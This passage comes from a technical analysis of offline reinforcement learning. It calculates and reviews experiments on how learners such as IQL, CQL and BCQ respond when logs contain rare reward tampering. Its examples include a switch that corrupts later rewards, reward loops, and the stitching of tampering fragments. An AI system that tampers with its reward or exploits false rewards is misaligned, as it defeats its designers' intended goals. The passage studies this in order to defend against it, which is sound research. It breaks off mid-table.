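The symbol **1**[·] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so actions worth more than V have weight τ and actions worth less have weight 1 − τ. (This τ is unrelated to BCQ's threshold.) The policy then maximises

$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

This is plain imitation, except that the exponential factor gives more weight to records whose actions have a higher *advantage*, Q − V. The parameter β sets how much more.

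The V that minimises the second loss is the τ-*expectile* of the logged actions' values. This is the number at which τ times the total distance to the values above it equals 1 − τ times the total distance to the values below it. At τ = 0.5, the expectile is the mean. If half of the logged actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the mean is 5 and the 0.9 expectile is 9, because 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.1 × (9 − 0). If only one action in ten is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the mean falls to 1 and the 0.9 expectile to 5.

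Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action, however rare that action is. In that limit, a single record of tampering determines the value of the state in which it occurred.

Implicit Q-learning uses separate functions for Q and V so that a lucky outcome doesn't make an action look better than it is. Q averages over the outcomes of each action, and V then takes an expectile over actions. A tampering attempt that yields a reward of 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise would have a Q-value of 1.0.

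### Weighted imitation in a single state

Take τ = 0.9 and β = 3 in the 10,000-decision example. With a tampering share p and a value gap Δ, the state value is

$$V=0.6+\Delta\,\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)(1-p)}$$

When tampering makes up 1 per cent of the logged actions, the fraction is 0.009/0.108, or 0.083. With a false reward of 1.0, V is 0.633, compared with an average logged reward of 0.604. Tampering has an advantage of 0.367 and a weight of 3.0, while honest work has an advantage of −0.033 and a weight of 0.9. The policy tampers in 3.2 per cent of decisions and earns an average intended reward of 0.581.

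V changes both weights by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ratio. The result is the same as with a KL penalty with λ = 1/β. Kostrikov and colleagues used β = 10 to steer a four-legged robot through mazes, which corresponds to λ = 0.1 and a tampering rate of 35.5 per cent. In the earlier state with honest actions worth 0.9 and 0.6, a policy with β = 3 picks the better action 38 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent in the log.

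With a false reward of 100 and a 1 per cent share, V rises to 8.9. Honest work now has an advantage of −8.3 and a weight of e^(−24.9), or about 0.00000000002, while the weight on tampering has 119 digits.

Weights that large would make training unstable, so implementations cap them. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weight at 100, which is also the default in d3rlpy and in Pearl, another open-source library. But the cap doesn't stop the weight on honest work from shrinking towards zero. With the cap, 100 tampering records have a combined weight of 10,000 and 9,900 honest records have a combined weight of less than a millionth, so the policy works honestly about once in 60 billion decisions.

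| Tampering share | V, reward 1.0 | Policy tampers, reward 1.0 | V, reward 100 | Policy tampers, reward 100, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.600 | 0.03% | 0.69 | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.604 | 0.3% | 1.49 | 58.9% |
| 1% | 0.633 | 3.2% | 8.88 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.729 | 14.9% | 32.6 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.877 | 45.4% | 69.4 | 100% |

The cap helps when tampering is very rare. Without it, a single record of 100 among 10,000 would make the policy tamper almost every time, whereas with it the policy tampers 1.3 per cent of the time. But with ten such records, the policy tampers more than half the time even with the cap.

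The tampering rate also depends on the library's default settings. When tampering makes up 1 per cent of the data and the false reward is 100, d3rlpy's defaults (τ = 0.7, β = 3) give a rate of 99.9 per cent, while Pearl's (τ = 0.5, β = 0.5) give 62.4 per cent.

Reward normalisation, a routine preprocessing step, changes these figures more than the cap does. For their walking and running robots, Kostrikov and colleagues divided every reward by the difference between the best and worst returns in the log. If a designer does this to the example, the value gap becomes exactly 1, whether the false reward was 1.0 or 100. At a 1 per cent share, the policy then tampers in 16.9 per cent of decisions, which is far better than the earlier 100 per cent but worse than the earlier 3.2 per cent. The step also shrinks the differences between honest rewards. If a log contains one reward of 100, the gap between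 honest actions worth 0.9 and 0.6 falls to 0.003, and the policy picks the better action 20.1 per cent of the time, hardly more often than the logged agents did. Leaving the step out can also lower returns. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, IQL's total return fell by 17.2 per cent without it.

### Inflated values in earlier states

Weighted imitation determines how often the policy tampers once it is in a state where it can. The inflated V affects whether the policy goes to such a state, because the backup uses V(s') as the value of arriving there. This effect depends heavily on τ.

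The earlier choice was between this state and honest work worth 1.0. With a false reward of 1.0, V is 0.633, so honest work has the higher value. With a false reward of 100, V is 8.9, so the tampering state does. The table shows how this comparison changes with the expectile at a 1 per cent share. The last column gives the false reward above which the tampering state has a higher value than honest work.

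| τ | V, reward 1.0 | V, reward 100 | False reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.604 | 1.59 | 40.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.609 | 2.89 | 18.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.633 | 8.88 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.800 | 50.3 | 1.4 |

At τ = 0.5, V is the average logged value, and the false reward needed is the same as for CQL. V reaches the midpoint between the values of honest work and tampering when the tampering share equals 1 − τ, which is 10 per cent at τ = 0.9 and 1 per cent at τ = 0.99.

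The effect compounds over several steps. Suppose a policy needs three decisions to reach the tampering state, and at each one 10 per cent of the logged agents took the step towards it, while the rest did honest work worth 1.0. The logged agents then reach the state once in a thousand attempts. In that state, tampering makes up 1 per cent of the decisions and earns a false reward of 100. At τ = 0.9, each step back halves the extra value, so the first step has a value of 2.97, against 1.0 for honest work. With β = 3 and a cap of 100, the policy reaches the state 97.6 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.5, each step back keeps only a tenth of the extra value, and the policy reaches the state 0.5 per cent of the time.

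Kostrikov and colleagues designed IQL to carry value back from rare successes to earlier states. They demonstrate this in a U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 at the goal, where a quarter of all moves land the agent in a random place. The log holds one optimal path and 99 random ones. A method that estimates the value of the logged behaviour and improves on it only once produced values that faded quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor. IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the true optimal values throughout the maze. IQL would have guided the policy to the goal just as well if the reward there had been false.

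Lowering the expectile τ therefore protects earlier states, but its effect on performance depends on the task. Kostrikov and colleagues found a high τ crucial in the robot mazes, where the log contains few good routes and the policy has to join pieces of bad ones. They used 0.9 there and 0.7 for walking and running. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a high τ cut total return by 16.2 per cent, so a designer can sometimes lower τ without losing performance.

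### The policy that V describes

The policy that IQL extracts does not quite match the value function V that it learns. Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023) prove in *IDQL* that the policy that would earn V is the logged behaviour with every action above V reweighted by τ and every action below V by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9 this multiplies the odds of tampering by nine, so a 1 per cent share becomes 8.3 per cent. The size of the false reward does not change this multiplier, because the weight depends only on whether an action is above or below V.

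The policy that IQL trains differs from the policy behind V. It tampers less often when the false reward is 1.0 (3.2 per cent against 8.3), but almost always when the false reward is 100. A designer could instead use the policy behind V, by drawing candidate actions from a model of the log and choosing among them with the weights τ and 1 − τ. That would limit tampering in this state to 8.3 per cent even at a reward of 100, but V would still be 8.9, so in earlier states the policy would still favour actions that lead here.

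Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tried the weighted choice but got better results by taking the candidate with the highest Q, probably because the weighted choice sometimes picks a poor action. When the policy takes the highest-Q candidate, it tampers as often as BCQ's sampling version does with the same number of candidates.

They also compared the expectile with a *quantile*, the value below which a set share of the values lie. Both did well on standard benchmarks, with the expectile slightly ahead overall, and Kostrikov and colleagues had also found expectiles somewhat better. For a log with rare tampering, a quantile looks safer. As long as tampering makes up less than 10 per cent of the decisions in a state, the 0.9 quantile of the logged values is 0.6, whether the false reward is 1.0 or 100, so no inflated value reaches earlier states. Honest work then keeps a weight of 1, and the cap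 limits how much more weight tampering can get. At a 1 per cent share and a false reward of 100, a cap of 100 holds tampering to 50.3 per cent of the policy's choices, and a cap of 10 holds it to 9.2 per cent. Above a 10 per cent share, however, the quantile rises to the full false reward. Good actions that are rarer than 10 per cent don't raise a quantile either, so the policy would be worse at reaching them.

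### What the policy network adds

The guarantee about unlogged actions covers the values, but the policy network can still produce an action that nobody logged. For continuous actions, Kostrikov and colleagues use a Gaussian policy, which has a single peak. Suppose honest work is a motor setting of 0.3 and tampering is 0.9, with a false reward of 1.0. If tampering makes up 20 per cent of the logged actions, it has 45.4 per cent of the total weight, and the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0.57, which matches neither action. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues show the same mismatch in a small problem with three good actions, and they replace the Gaussian with a *diffusion model*, a generative network that can represent several peaks. A Gaussian could land on unlogged tampering this way, but only by accident, because the data contain no reward for that action.

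Some variants lack the guarantee. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) mentions an alternative last step in which the policy maximises Q directly, with an imitation term like the one in TD3+BC. This step uses Q's estimates for any action the policy proposes, including unlogged ones, so an overestimate for unlogged tampering could again steer the policy toward it.

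Weighted imitation also has an advantage that the one-state example doesn't show. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) credit weighted imitation for IQL's resilience to random errors in the data.

### How well IQL picks up rare high rewards in practice

The calculations assume that training finds the exact optimum. In *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested how strongly deep networks respond to rare high returns, although all of their rewards were genuine. For each of four simulated robots, they mixed data from an expert or moderately good policy with data from a random one, so that the better data made up 1, 5, 10 or 50 per cent of the total. When the good data was rare, IQL, CQL and TD3+BC all made only partial use of it.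 Hong and colleagues explain that these methods keep the new policy close to the average logged behaviour, which is mostly random in such a log.

This is mildly encouraging, since the same tie should keep the policy from learning rare tampering. But a robot has to take hundreds of good actions in a row to match an expert's return, while tampering may take only one action. A policy could therefore learn tampering much more easily than these results suggest.

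Hong and colleagues treat the weak response as a fault and correct it by sampling high-return episodes more often. They rescale returns to between 0 and 1 and weight each episode by e^(return/α), where α is a constant. With this change, 5 to 10 per cent good data was enough to reach expert performance. In the 10,000-decision log with a 1 per cent tampering share, an α of 0.1 would raise tampering to 99.6 per cent of the sampled records before IQL applied any weights of its own. Because of the rescaling, that figure is the same whether the false reward is 1.0 or 100.

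## A switch that corrupts every later reward

In the 10,000-decision log, an act of tampering raises one reward and then the episode ends. But an agent that changes the reward function itself can corrupt every later reward. This makes tampering far more valuable, although it adds only one unusual action to the log.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated reward-function tampering in 2021 with a gridworld called Rocks and Diamonds. In the version in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a public collection of test environments, the agent receives the reward for every item in the goal area again at each step, and a switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +1. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, raised the false reward for a rock to +10, although the designers still want only diamonds. In their online experiments,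 an ordinary learner exploited the switch.

### A hypothetical log of 1,000 episodes

Suppose a log from this gridworld holds 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. For simplicity, the agent collects one item per step and receives its reward. In 990 episodes, it collects only diamonds and earns 100. In each of the other 10, it collects nine diamonds, presses the switch at step 10 for no reward, and then collects rocks for the remaining 90 steps. These episodes each have a logged return of 909 and an intended return of −81. The results below are calculated from this hypothetical log rather than measured in an experiment.

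The 900 rocks are tampering transitions because tampering raised their rewards, but the switch press that raised those rewards is not, because its own logged reward of 0 is correct. How common tampering looks therefore depends on what one counts and where.

| What one counts | Records | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses in the whole log | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| False rewards in the whole log | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
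| Presses among decisions at step 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Rocks among decisions at any one step after a press | 10 | 10 | 100% |

For methods that compare actions within a state, the shares that matter are 1 per cent at step 10 and 100 per cent afterwards.

### When the state records the switch

In DeepMind's version, the agent can see the switch's position because the board shows a different symbol for each one. The calculation here defines the state as the step number and the switch's position. The states after a press therefore have separate support from the ordinary states, and their support contains only one action, collecting rocks.

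No method discourages collecting rocks there. A policy that collects them does exactly what the logged agents did, so the KL and CQL penalties are zero, and BCQ allows no other action. The count-based rule lowers the score of rocks, but the log contains no other action to prefer. Even plain imitation, which did well on the 10,000-decision log, would collect rocks for the rest of the episode once the switch was on.

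The protection therefore depends on the single decision at step 10. Pressing the switch and then collecting 90 rocks has a logged value of 900, while collecting 91 diamonds has a value of 91. The value gap is 809, and the tampering share is 1 per cent.

| Rule | Result with ten presses | Needed to make pressing the less likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based, b = 3 | Presses every time | b above 31 |
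| KL penalty, λ = 1 | Presses practically every time | λ above 176 |
| CQL, α = 4 | Presses every time | α above 16 |
| BCQ, threshold 0.3 | Never presses | Holds for up to 230 presses |

The count-based rule subtracts its penalty at each of the 91 remaining steps, so thin coverage after the press does lower the tampering route's score. With b = 3, the penalties total 86 for the tampering route and 9 for the honest one, leaving scores of 814 and 82. Even with only one pressing episode in the log, the tampering route would score 627. If b is above 31, the policy takes the honest route, but the penalty on each honest step, which has 990 records, is then about as large as the reward for a diamond. At that b, an honest action with 100 records would lose 3.1 points, more than the difference between a diamond and a correctly rewarded rock.

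The KL penalty fails because the policy incurs it once but benefits 90 times from pressing the switch. Always pressing adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence at step 10 and none afterwards. Even at λ = 100, the policy presses in 97 per cent of episodes. At that strength, a difference of 2 points between two other actions changes their odds by only 2 per cent, so the policy learns almost nothing else from the log.

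Opryshko and colleagues found a similar difficulty with penalties on occupancy. They looked for a penalty strength that would rank a policy trained on the intended reward above both a cautious starting policy and a tampering policy. For Rocks and Diamonds, they found none in any of ten training runs, with either of two divergences.

The CQL figure applies to a policy that always takes the highest-valued action. At α = 4, three presses in 1,000 episodes would be enough to make that policy tamper.

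BCQ still avoids tampering because pressing the switch is only 0.01 times as common as the honest action, and its test doesn't depend on the size of the gap. The sampling version with ten candidates again tampers 9.6 per cent of the time, which lowers the average intended return from 100 to about 83.

BCQ protects the policy only while the switch is off. If the policy steps on the switch by accident, or someone starts it on a board where the switch is already on, collecting diamonds is no longer an eligible action. If the ten logged agents had instead pressed the switch by accident and mostly gone on collecting diamonds, with rocks at 10 per cent of the records after the press, BCQ would exclude collecting rocks after the press as well.

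### Why the gap is so large

The gap grows with the number of steps left, so discounting matters much more here than in the one-step example. DeepMind's suite uses no discounting, but Opryshko and colleagues trained their gridworld agents with a discount factor of 0.95, which reduces the gap from 809 to 168. CQL with α = 4 would then reject the ten presses, since any α above 3.4 is enough. A KL penalty would still need a λ of about 37. Opryshko and colleagues also scaled rewards to between −1 and 1, but this shrinks differences in honest reward along with the gap, as reward normalisation did for IQL.

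Clipping helps less against persistent tampering than against a single reward of 100. If honest work pays 0.6 and tampering pays a plausible 1.0, one step of tampering gains 0.4 and 90 steps gain 36. (In this particular log clipping would work well, because a diamond already pays the maximum of 1.)

The original switch, which makes each rock give a reward of only +1, can also produce a large gap. DeepMind's main board has three rocks and one diamond, and all four fit in the goal area. With the switch on, they give a total reward of 4 per step, compared with 1 for the diamond alone. Over 90 steps, the gap would be up to 270, minus the reward lost while pushing the rocks. If each rock gave +10, the limit would be 2,700.

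The damage can also outlast the tampering. Walking on the switch again resets it, but Opryshko and colleagues note that the agent cannot remove a rock once it has pushed it into the goal area. The intended reward would keep falling by 1 per rock at every step, even after someone reset the switch.

The calculation assumes that the agent has one chance to press the switch. The real board doesn't show the step number, so the agent may face the same choice many times. If every decision with the switch off belonged to one state, the ten presses would make up 0.01 per cent of 99,100 decisions. BCQ could then exclude them more easily, but a stochastic policy has to press only once to corrupt every later reward. A policy that presses with a probability of 1 per cent at each step presses at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step episodes.

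### When the state hides the switch

If the log doesn't record the switch, a rock collected after a press looks the same as any other rock, and the learner averages their rewards. The switch could go unrecorded if the reward parameter is in a configuration file and the log stores only images from the agent's camera.

If a fraction f of the rock records in a state are corrupted, the average reward for a rock is 10f − (1 − f). This exceeds the diamond's reward of 1 only when

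$$f > \frac{2}{11} \approx 18.2\%$$

At each step after step 10, the log has ten corrupted rock records, each with a reward of +10. Honest agents that collect rocks by mistake make the log safer here, because their records show the true reward of −1. If none of the 990 honest agents collects a rock, rocks appear to be worth 10. If 2 per cent of them do, about 20 correct records lower the average to 2.7, which is still above the 1 for a diamond. Diamonds have the higher average only when there are more than 45 mistakes per step, a rate of about 4.5 per cent.

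Hiding the switch also removes most of the gap. Collecting a rock leads to the same recorded next state as collecting a diamond, so the later rewards cancel and only the difference in reward at the current step remains. With 2 per cent mistakes, that difference is 1.7 and rocks make up 3 per cent of the decisions. BCQ rejects rocks, and so does CQL for any α above about 0.1. A KL penalty with λ = 1 lets the policy collect rocks 14 per cent of the time, and the count-based rule with b = 3 still picks them every time.

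However, the policy wouldn't learn to press the switch. In the log, pressing it appears to be a wasted step because it gives a reward of 0 and leads to the same recorded state as collecting a diamond, which gives 1. So a policy that learned to prefer rocks would collect them with the switch off and receive −1 each time. A little new experience would correct its estimate of their value, as it would correct an extrapolation error.

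This depends on a learner that uses only the current state as input and backs up values one step at a time. A learner with memory could connect the press with what followed. A Decision Transformer could too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this kind of model imitates logged sequences and takes a desired return as an input. Only the ten episodes in which the agent pressed the switch returned more than 100, so a designer who asked for a return of 900 would probably get a policy that presses it.

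The boundary between an observed and a hidden switch is also less clear for a neural network. In DeepMind's code, a board is a grid of numbers, and turning on the rock switch changes one number from 5 to 6. A network that gives little weight to that cell would treat the two boards alike and average their rewards, at least early in training.

In Everitt and colleagues' gridworld with fake diamonds, tampering is visible but looks like success. The agent sees only four squares, and the fakes stay in view as it moves. The board has one real diamond, so in its logs only a tampering agent would see four diamonds in the goal area. That view would have its own support in the data and a high logged reward, which backups would carry to the square where the agent picks up the fakes. The learner would treat this as an observed switch, even though the agent can't tell from any single image that the diamonds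 are fake.

### Stitching parts of different episodes

The ten tampering agents in the log were perfectly consistent, but a policy can learn to tamper from less consistent examples. Value backups allow *stitching*, which *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as combining segments of different trajectories into new ones that the dataset doesn't contain. If one episode reaches a state and another collects high rewards from there, the backup adds those rewards to the value of the first episode's route.

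Suppose each of the ten agents collects rocks for only 30 of the 90 steps after the press, and diamonds for the rest. Three collect their rocks early, three in the middle and four at the end. The best logged episode returns 369. But at every step some agent collected a rock and received 10, so plain Q-learning picks a rock every time and estimates a return of 909. The gap for pressing the switch becomes 809, compared with 269 for what the agents did. The learned policy tampers three times as much after the press as any agent in the log. With the switch on, BCQ would also always collect rocks, because they make up 30 or 40 per cent of the records at each step.

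A log may not contain a single complete example of tampering. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which trains a scheduling system on random solutions, makes a similar point about good behaviour. The chance of logging a complete optimal trajectory falls exponentially with its length, while useful pieces scattered over many trajectories are much more likely.

The same holds for tampering that takes several actions. Suppose it takes five, and 25 per cent of the logged agents take the required action at each stage. The 1,000 episodes start at random stages, 200 at each. An agent that starts at the first stage completes the sequence about once in a thousand attempts, so there is an 82 per cent chance that no episode contains all five actions. But BCQ tests how common each action is in its own state, not how common the whole sequence is. Each required action has a share of 25 per cent,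 just above BCQ's threshold of 23.1 per cent, so BCQ's policy takes all five every time if the false reward at the end is high enough.

Deep networks can also stitch, as IQL does in the robot mazes. In an example from *QHyer* (2026), IQL's route to the goal joins segments from several logged policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the Decision Transformer as weaker at stitching, because it imitates whole sequences from the data. This weakness might protect a policy when the log contains only pieces of a tampering sequence, but not when it contains ten complete ones.

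Stitching is harder when episodes don't pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, call it *exact stitching* when the episodes share a state and *generalized stitching* when they don't. They compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path rarely does. In most realistic tasks, as with the fly, paths rarely cross, so a network can join two episodes only by giving similar values to similar states.

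They tested both in an online task where agents carry boxes across a grid. For exact stitching, the agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The agents did worse as the number of boxes grew, partly because they reached arrangements they had never seen in training. In an offline setting, a pessimistic method might penalise such unfamiliar states and prevent some tampering.

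Choosing a learner that doesn't use backups may not prevent stitching. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the total reward of whole episodes, could stitch too. Methods with backups did slightly better, but network size made a much bigger difference. These agents collected their own data, so the results may not apply to a fixed log. Still, they suggest that larger models could become better at assembling tampering from scattered pieces.

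### Loops

An agent can also tamper repeatedly if it can return to where it started. In Box Moving, another gridworld from Opryshko and colleagues, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards. A cell at the bottom gives a false reward of +5 whenever the agent triggers it, so the policy with the highest reward keeps moving the box down to trigger it again.

One recorded pass through such a loop is enough for plain Q-learning to prefer tampering for the rest of the episode. Suppose an agent takes one step to collect a false +5 and another to return to the same state, then goes back to honest work that gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent has gained 3 more points than two honest steps would have given. But Q-learning solves the environment that the log defines, in which the loop is always available. With a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever has a value of 251, compared with 100 for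 honest work forever.

The learner may even infer a reward loop that doesn't exist. Opryshko and colleagues added a hidden button to a robot-arm task. The button gives a reward of +50 only once, after the arm has stayed in a small region for 15 steps. If a log of such a task didn't record whether the button had already given its reward, the learner could value each return to the region as though it would earn another 50.

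Penalties for departing from the log work better against loops than against the switch, because the policy must repeat the rare action, and is penalised for it, on each pass. At a 1 per cent share and λ = 1, the KL value penalty for always taking the loop is 4.6 points per pass, more than the 3 points gained. If the false reward were 10 instead of 5, each pass would gain 8 points, which would exceed the penalty.

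## Experiments with wrong and corrupted rewards

The tampering rates so far were calculated from small, invented logs, on the assumption that training finds the exact optimum. Deep networks trained on large logs may behave differently, and nobody seems to have tested them on logs that contain tampering. Two groups have, however, trained offline learners on other kinds of false reward. Li and colleagues replaced every reward in a log with a wrong one, and Yang and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of the transitions.

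### Logs in which every reward is wrong

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, nearly all on two public benchmarks, D4RL (logs from simulated robots) and Meta-World (tasks for a robot arm). They gave each log three sets of wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then scored the learned policies by the true reward.

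The learners were CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer, and two algorithms with theoretical guarantees of pessimism, ATAC and PSPI. The last two evaluate each policy using the lowest value estimates for it that fit the logged data.

D4RL names each log after the agents that made it. A "medium" log comes from a partly trained agent, and a "medium-replay" log holds the experience an agent gathered while learning. A "medium-expert" log mixes equal amounts of data from a medium agent and an expert. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table compares scores after training on true rewards and on reversed ones.

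| Log | Logged agents | ATAC, true | ATAC, reversed | IQL, true | IQL, reversed | CQL, true | CQL, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 48.1 | 61.0 | 3.5 | 79.7 | 5.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 53.3 | 81.4 | 14.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 85.7 | 42.3 | 57.7 | 0.2 | 74.1 | 0.2 |
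| Walker2d, expert | 107.1 | 110.2 | 107.8 | 110.9 | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 41.4 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 57.2 | 42.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 41.0 | 94.8 | 37.9 | 75.2 | 42.4 |

The most surprising result comes from the hopper medium log. The robot's true reward is a bonus for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Reversing the signs penalizes standing, so an agent that could explore would soon learn to fall over. Yet ATAC's policy stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the logged agents. ATAC scored 91.5 with reversed rewards, 94.0 with zero rewards and 92.3 with random ones, all higher than its 84.8 with the true rewards.

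This happened because the log had no data on falling. The logged episodes ended when the robot fell, and in the logs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final transition of each fall. A pessimistic learner assumes that anything outside the data is very bad, and the only way for a hopper to stay inside the data for 1,000 steps is to keep hopping. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay inside the data a *survival instinct*.

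The survival instinct protects a policy less when the log contains many ways of staying upright, as the medium-replay logs do. Reversing the rewards lowered ATAC's score from 101.5 to 48.1 on hopper and from 85.7 to 42.3 on walker2d, a two-legged robot. The robot could stay upright at different speeds, so the wrong reward had more influence.

IQL and CQL seem to do far worse on those logs, but the wrong rewards may not be the cause. When Li and colleagues removed the records of falls but kept the true rewards, CQL's score on the walker2d medium log dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, and IQL's score on hopper medium-replay dropped from 61.0 to 6.1. Training probably became unstable without those records. On the walker2d expert log, where the robot almost never fell, CQL scored about 108 with every set of rewards.

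The halfcheetah logs avoid this complication because every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and they give the clearest evidence about tampering. In the medium-expert log, the medium agent's data scores 40.7 on average and the expert's 88.1. Reversing the rewards makes the medium agent look better, and ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL all ended up between 37.9 and 42.4, close to the medium agent's average. If the log had contained data from tampering agents in place of the medium agent's, these learners would presumably have learned to tamper.

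The same policies did not run backwards, although reversed rewards favour that even more, because neither agent in the log did it. On a log of random movements, CQL with reversed rewards scored −5.4, worse than a random policy, probably because that log contains some backward movement. (The medium-expert log isn't a test of a 50 per cent share within a state. The two agents move at different speeds, so they probably visit different states.)

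Li and colleagues conditioned the Decision Transformer on returns from the top 10 per cent of the medium-expert log, as measured by the logged reward. It scored 78.8 with true rewards and 78.3 with reversed ones, so the target return seems to have had little effect on its behaviour. A designer who conditions such a model on a return that only tampering agents achieved might therefore not get a tampering policy.

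All these scores are somewhat inflated. For each log and each set of rewards, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of a learner's pessimism, kept the one with the best true reward, and then trained ten new agents with it. A designer who has only the false reward can't choose settings this way.

### Maximising the logged reward inside the support

The theorem mentioned under count-based penalties, which Li and colleagues call Proposition 1, explains these results. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem:

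$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1[\mu(s_t,a_t)=0]\Big]\le 0$$

Here r̃ is the logged reward and μ(s,a) is how often the data contains action a in state s. The policy collects as much logged reward as it can using only actions that appear in the data. The approximation improves as the learner becomes more pessimistic.

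The proof covers every reward function that agrees with the log where there is data and takes any value from −R to 1 elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible under all of these functions at once. One of them gives a large penalty for every step outside the data, so a policy can do well under it only if it rarely leaves the data. The number R measures how pessimistic the algorithm is.

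The constraint therefore rules out unlogged tampering, but the objective favours any that is in the log. The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to delete all the tampering records so that tampering falls outside the support. Li and colleagues tried something similar with unsafe transitions.

The constraint counts even an extremely rare action as inside the support, which seems to conflict with the thresholds calculated for individual methods. They differ because the theorem's error term disappears only as the log becomes infinitely large. With a finite log, the guarantee is weaker for a policy whose actions are rare in the data. The theorem therefore doesn't determine what a learner does with rare tampering in a finite log, which depends on the method.

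Li and colleagues prove the result for several methods, including ATAC, PSPI, the several-step count-based rule and the minimum-count filter of Liu and colleagues, but not for CQL or IQL. The theorem assumes logged rewards between −1 and 1, so a false reward of 100 would require scaling the reward down or scaling the pessimism up to match.

### When staying inside the data is enough

Wrong rewards did little harm on the hopper medium log because almost any policy that stayed within the log's support performed well. Li and colleagues call this property *positive data bias*. They consider every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem for some wrong reward, and find the largest amount, ε, by which such a policy's true return falls short of the best possible. The bias is 1/ε.

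Nobody can check every policy, so they estimate the bias by training on the three sets of wrong rewards and taking the lowest true return, J_min:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{J^*}{J^*-J_{\min}}$$

J\* is the best achievable return, and the estimate is infinite if J_min reaches J\*. With J\* set to an expert's score of 100, the estimate from ATAC's results is 11.8 for the hopper medium log, 1.9 for hopper medium-replay and 1.7 for halfcheetah medium-expert.

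Positive bias often arises because people stop episodes that go badly. Li and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Every logged episode that touched lava ended early, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. They trained a count-based learner on each of the three wrong rewards, and it reached the key every time, while an imitator failed to. The learner gives the lowest value to whatever follows an early ending, so it learns to follow the longest routes in the data, which lead to the key.

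This effect can be strong, as experiments on Meta-World show. Each log held ten episodes from a hand-written controller and 100 from the same controller with heavy noise. Successful episodes ended with a flag that marks the goal as a state where the arm can stay, while failed ones stopped after 500 steps. With reversed rewards, every extra step added to the return, so the failed episodes generally had much higher logged returns. Even so, ATAC's policy inserted a peg in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 82 per cent when it learned from true rewards. IQL's success rate fell from 60 per cent with true rewards to 11 per cent with reversed ones.

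A tampered log may well lack positive bias. In the 10,000-decision log, a policy that always tampers stays inside the support and earns the highest logged reward, but it earns an intended reward of 0, although 0.6 was possible. The estimated bias is 0.6/(0.6 − 0) = 1, the lowest possible value when returns are never negative. Under the formal definition, a single tampering record is enough to cause this, because it puts tampering inside the support.

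The bias that comes from how episodes end can also work against the designers when the data contains tampering. People stop episodes that look bad, but a tampered episode looks good, so they let it continue. If an agent in Meta-World had found a way to trigger the success flag, its episodes would have ended in a state that the learner treats as a safe place to stay. The survival instinct would then push the policy towards tampering, possibly even if someone had corrected every reward in the log. Li and colleagues warn more generally that even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour where the data's bias opposes what the user wants.

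### Corrupting 30 per cent of the transitions

Yang and colleagues measured how much performance offline learners lose when part of a log is corrupt. They used the medium-replay logs for the same three robots and corrupted one element at a time in 30 per cent of the transitions: the state, the action, the reward or the next state. In the random version, they added noise of up to one standard deviation to states, actions and next states. They replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because small errors in rewards hardly affected the learners. In the adversarial version, they corrupted rewards by reversing their signs and used an optimisation procedure to choose the most damaging changes to the other elements.

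Besides CQL and IQL, they tested EDAC and MSG, which estimate uncertainty from groups of Q-networks and had been among the strongest offline methods. The table gives each learner's average loss over all four kinds of corruption and its average score when only rewards were corrupted.

| Learner | Loss, random | Loss, adversarial | Score, random rewards | Score, reversed rewards |
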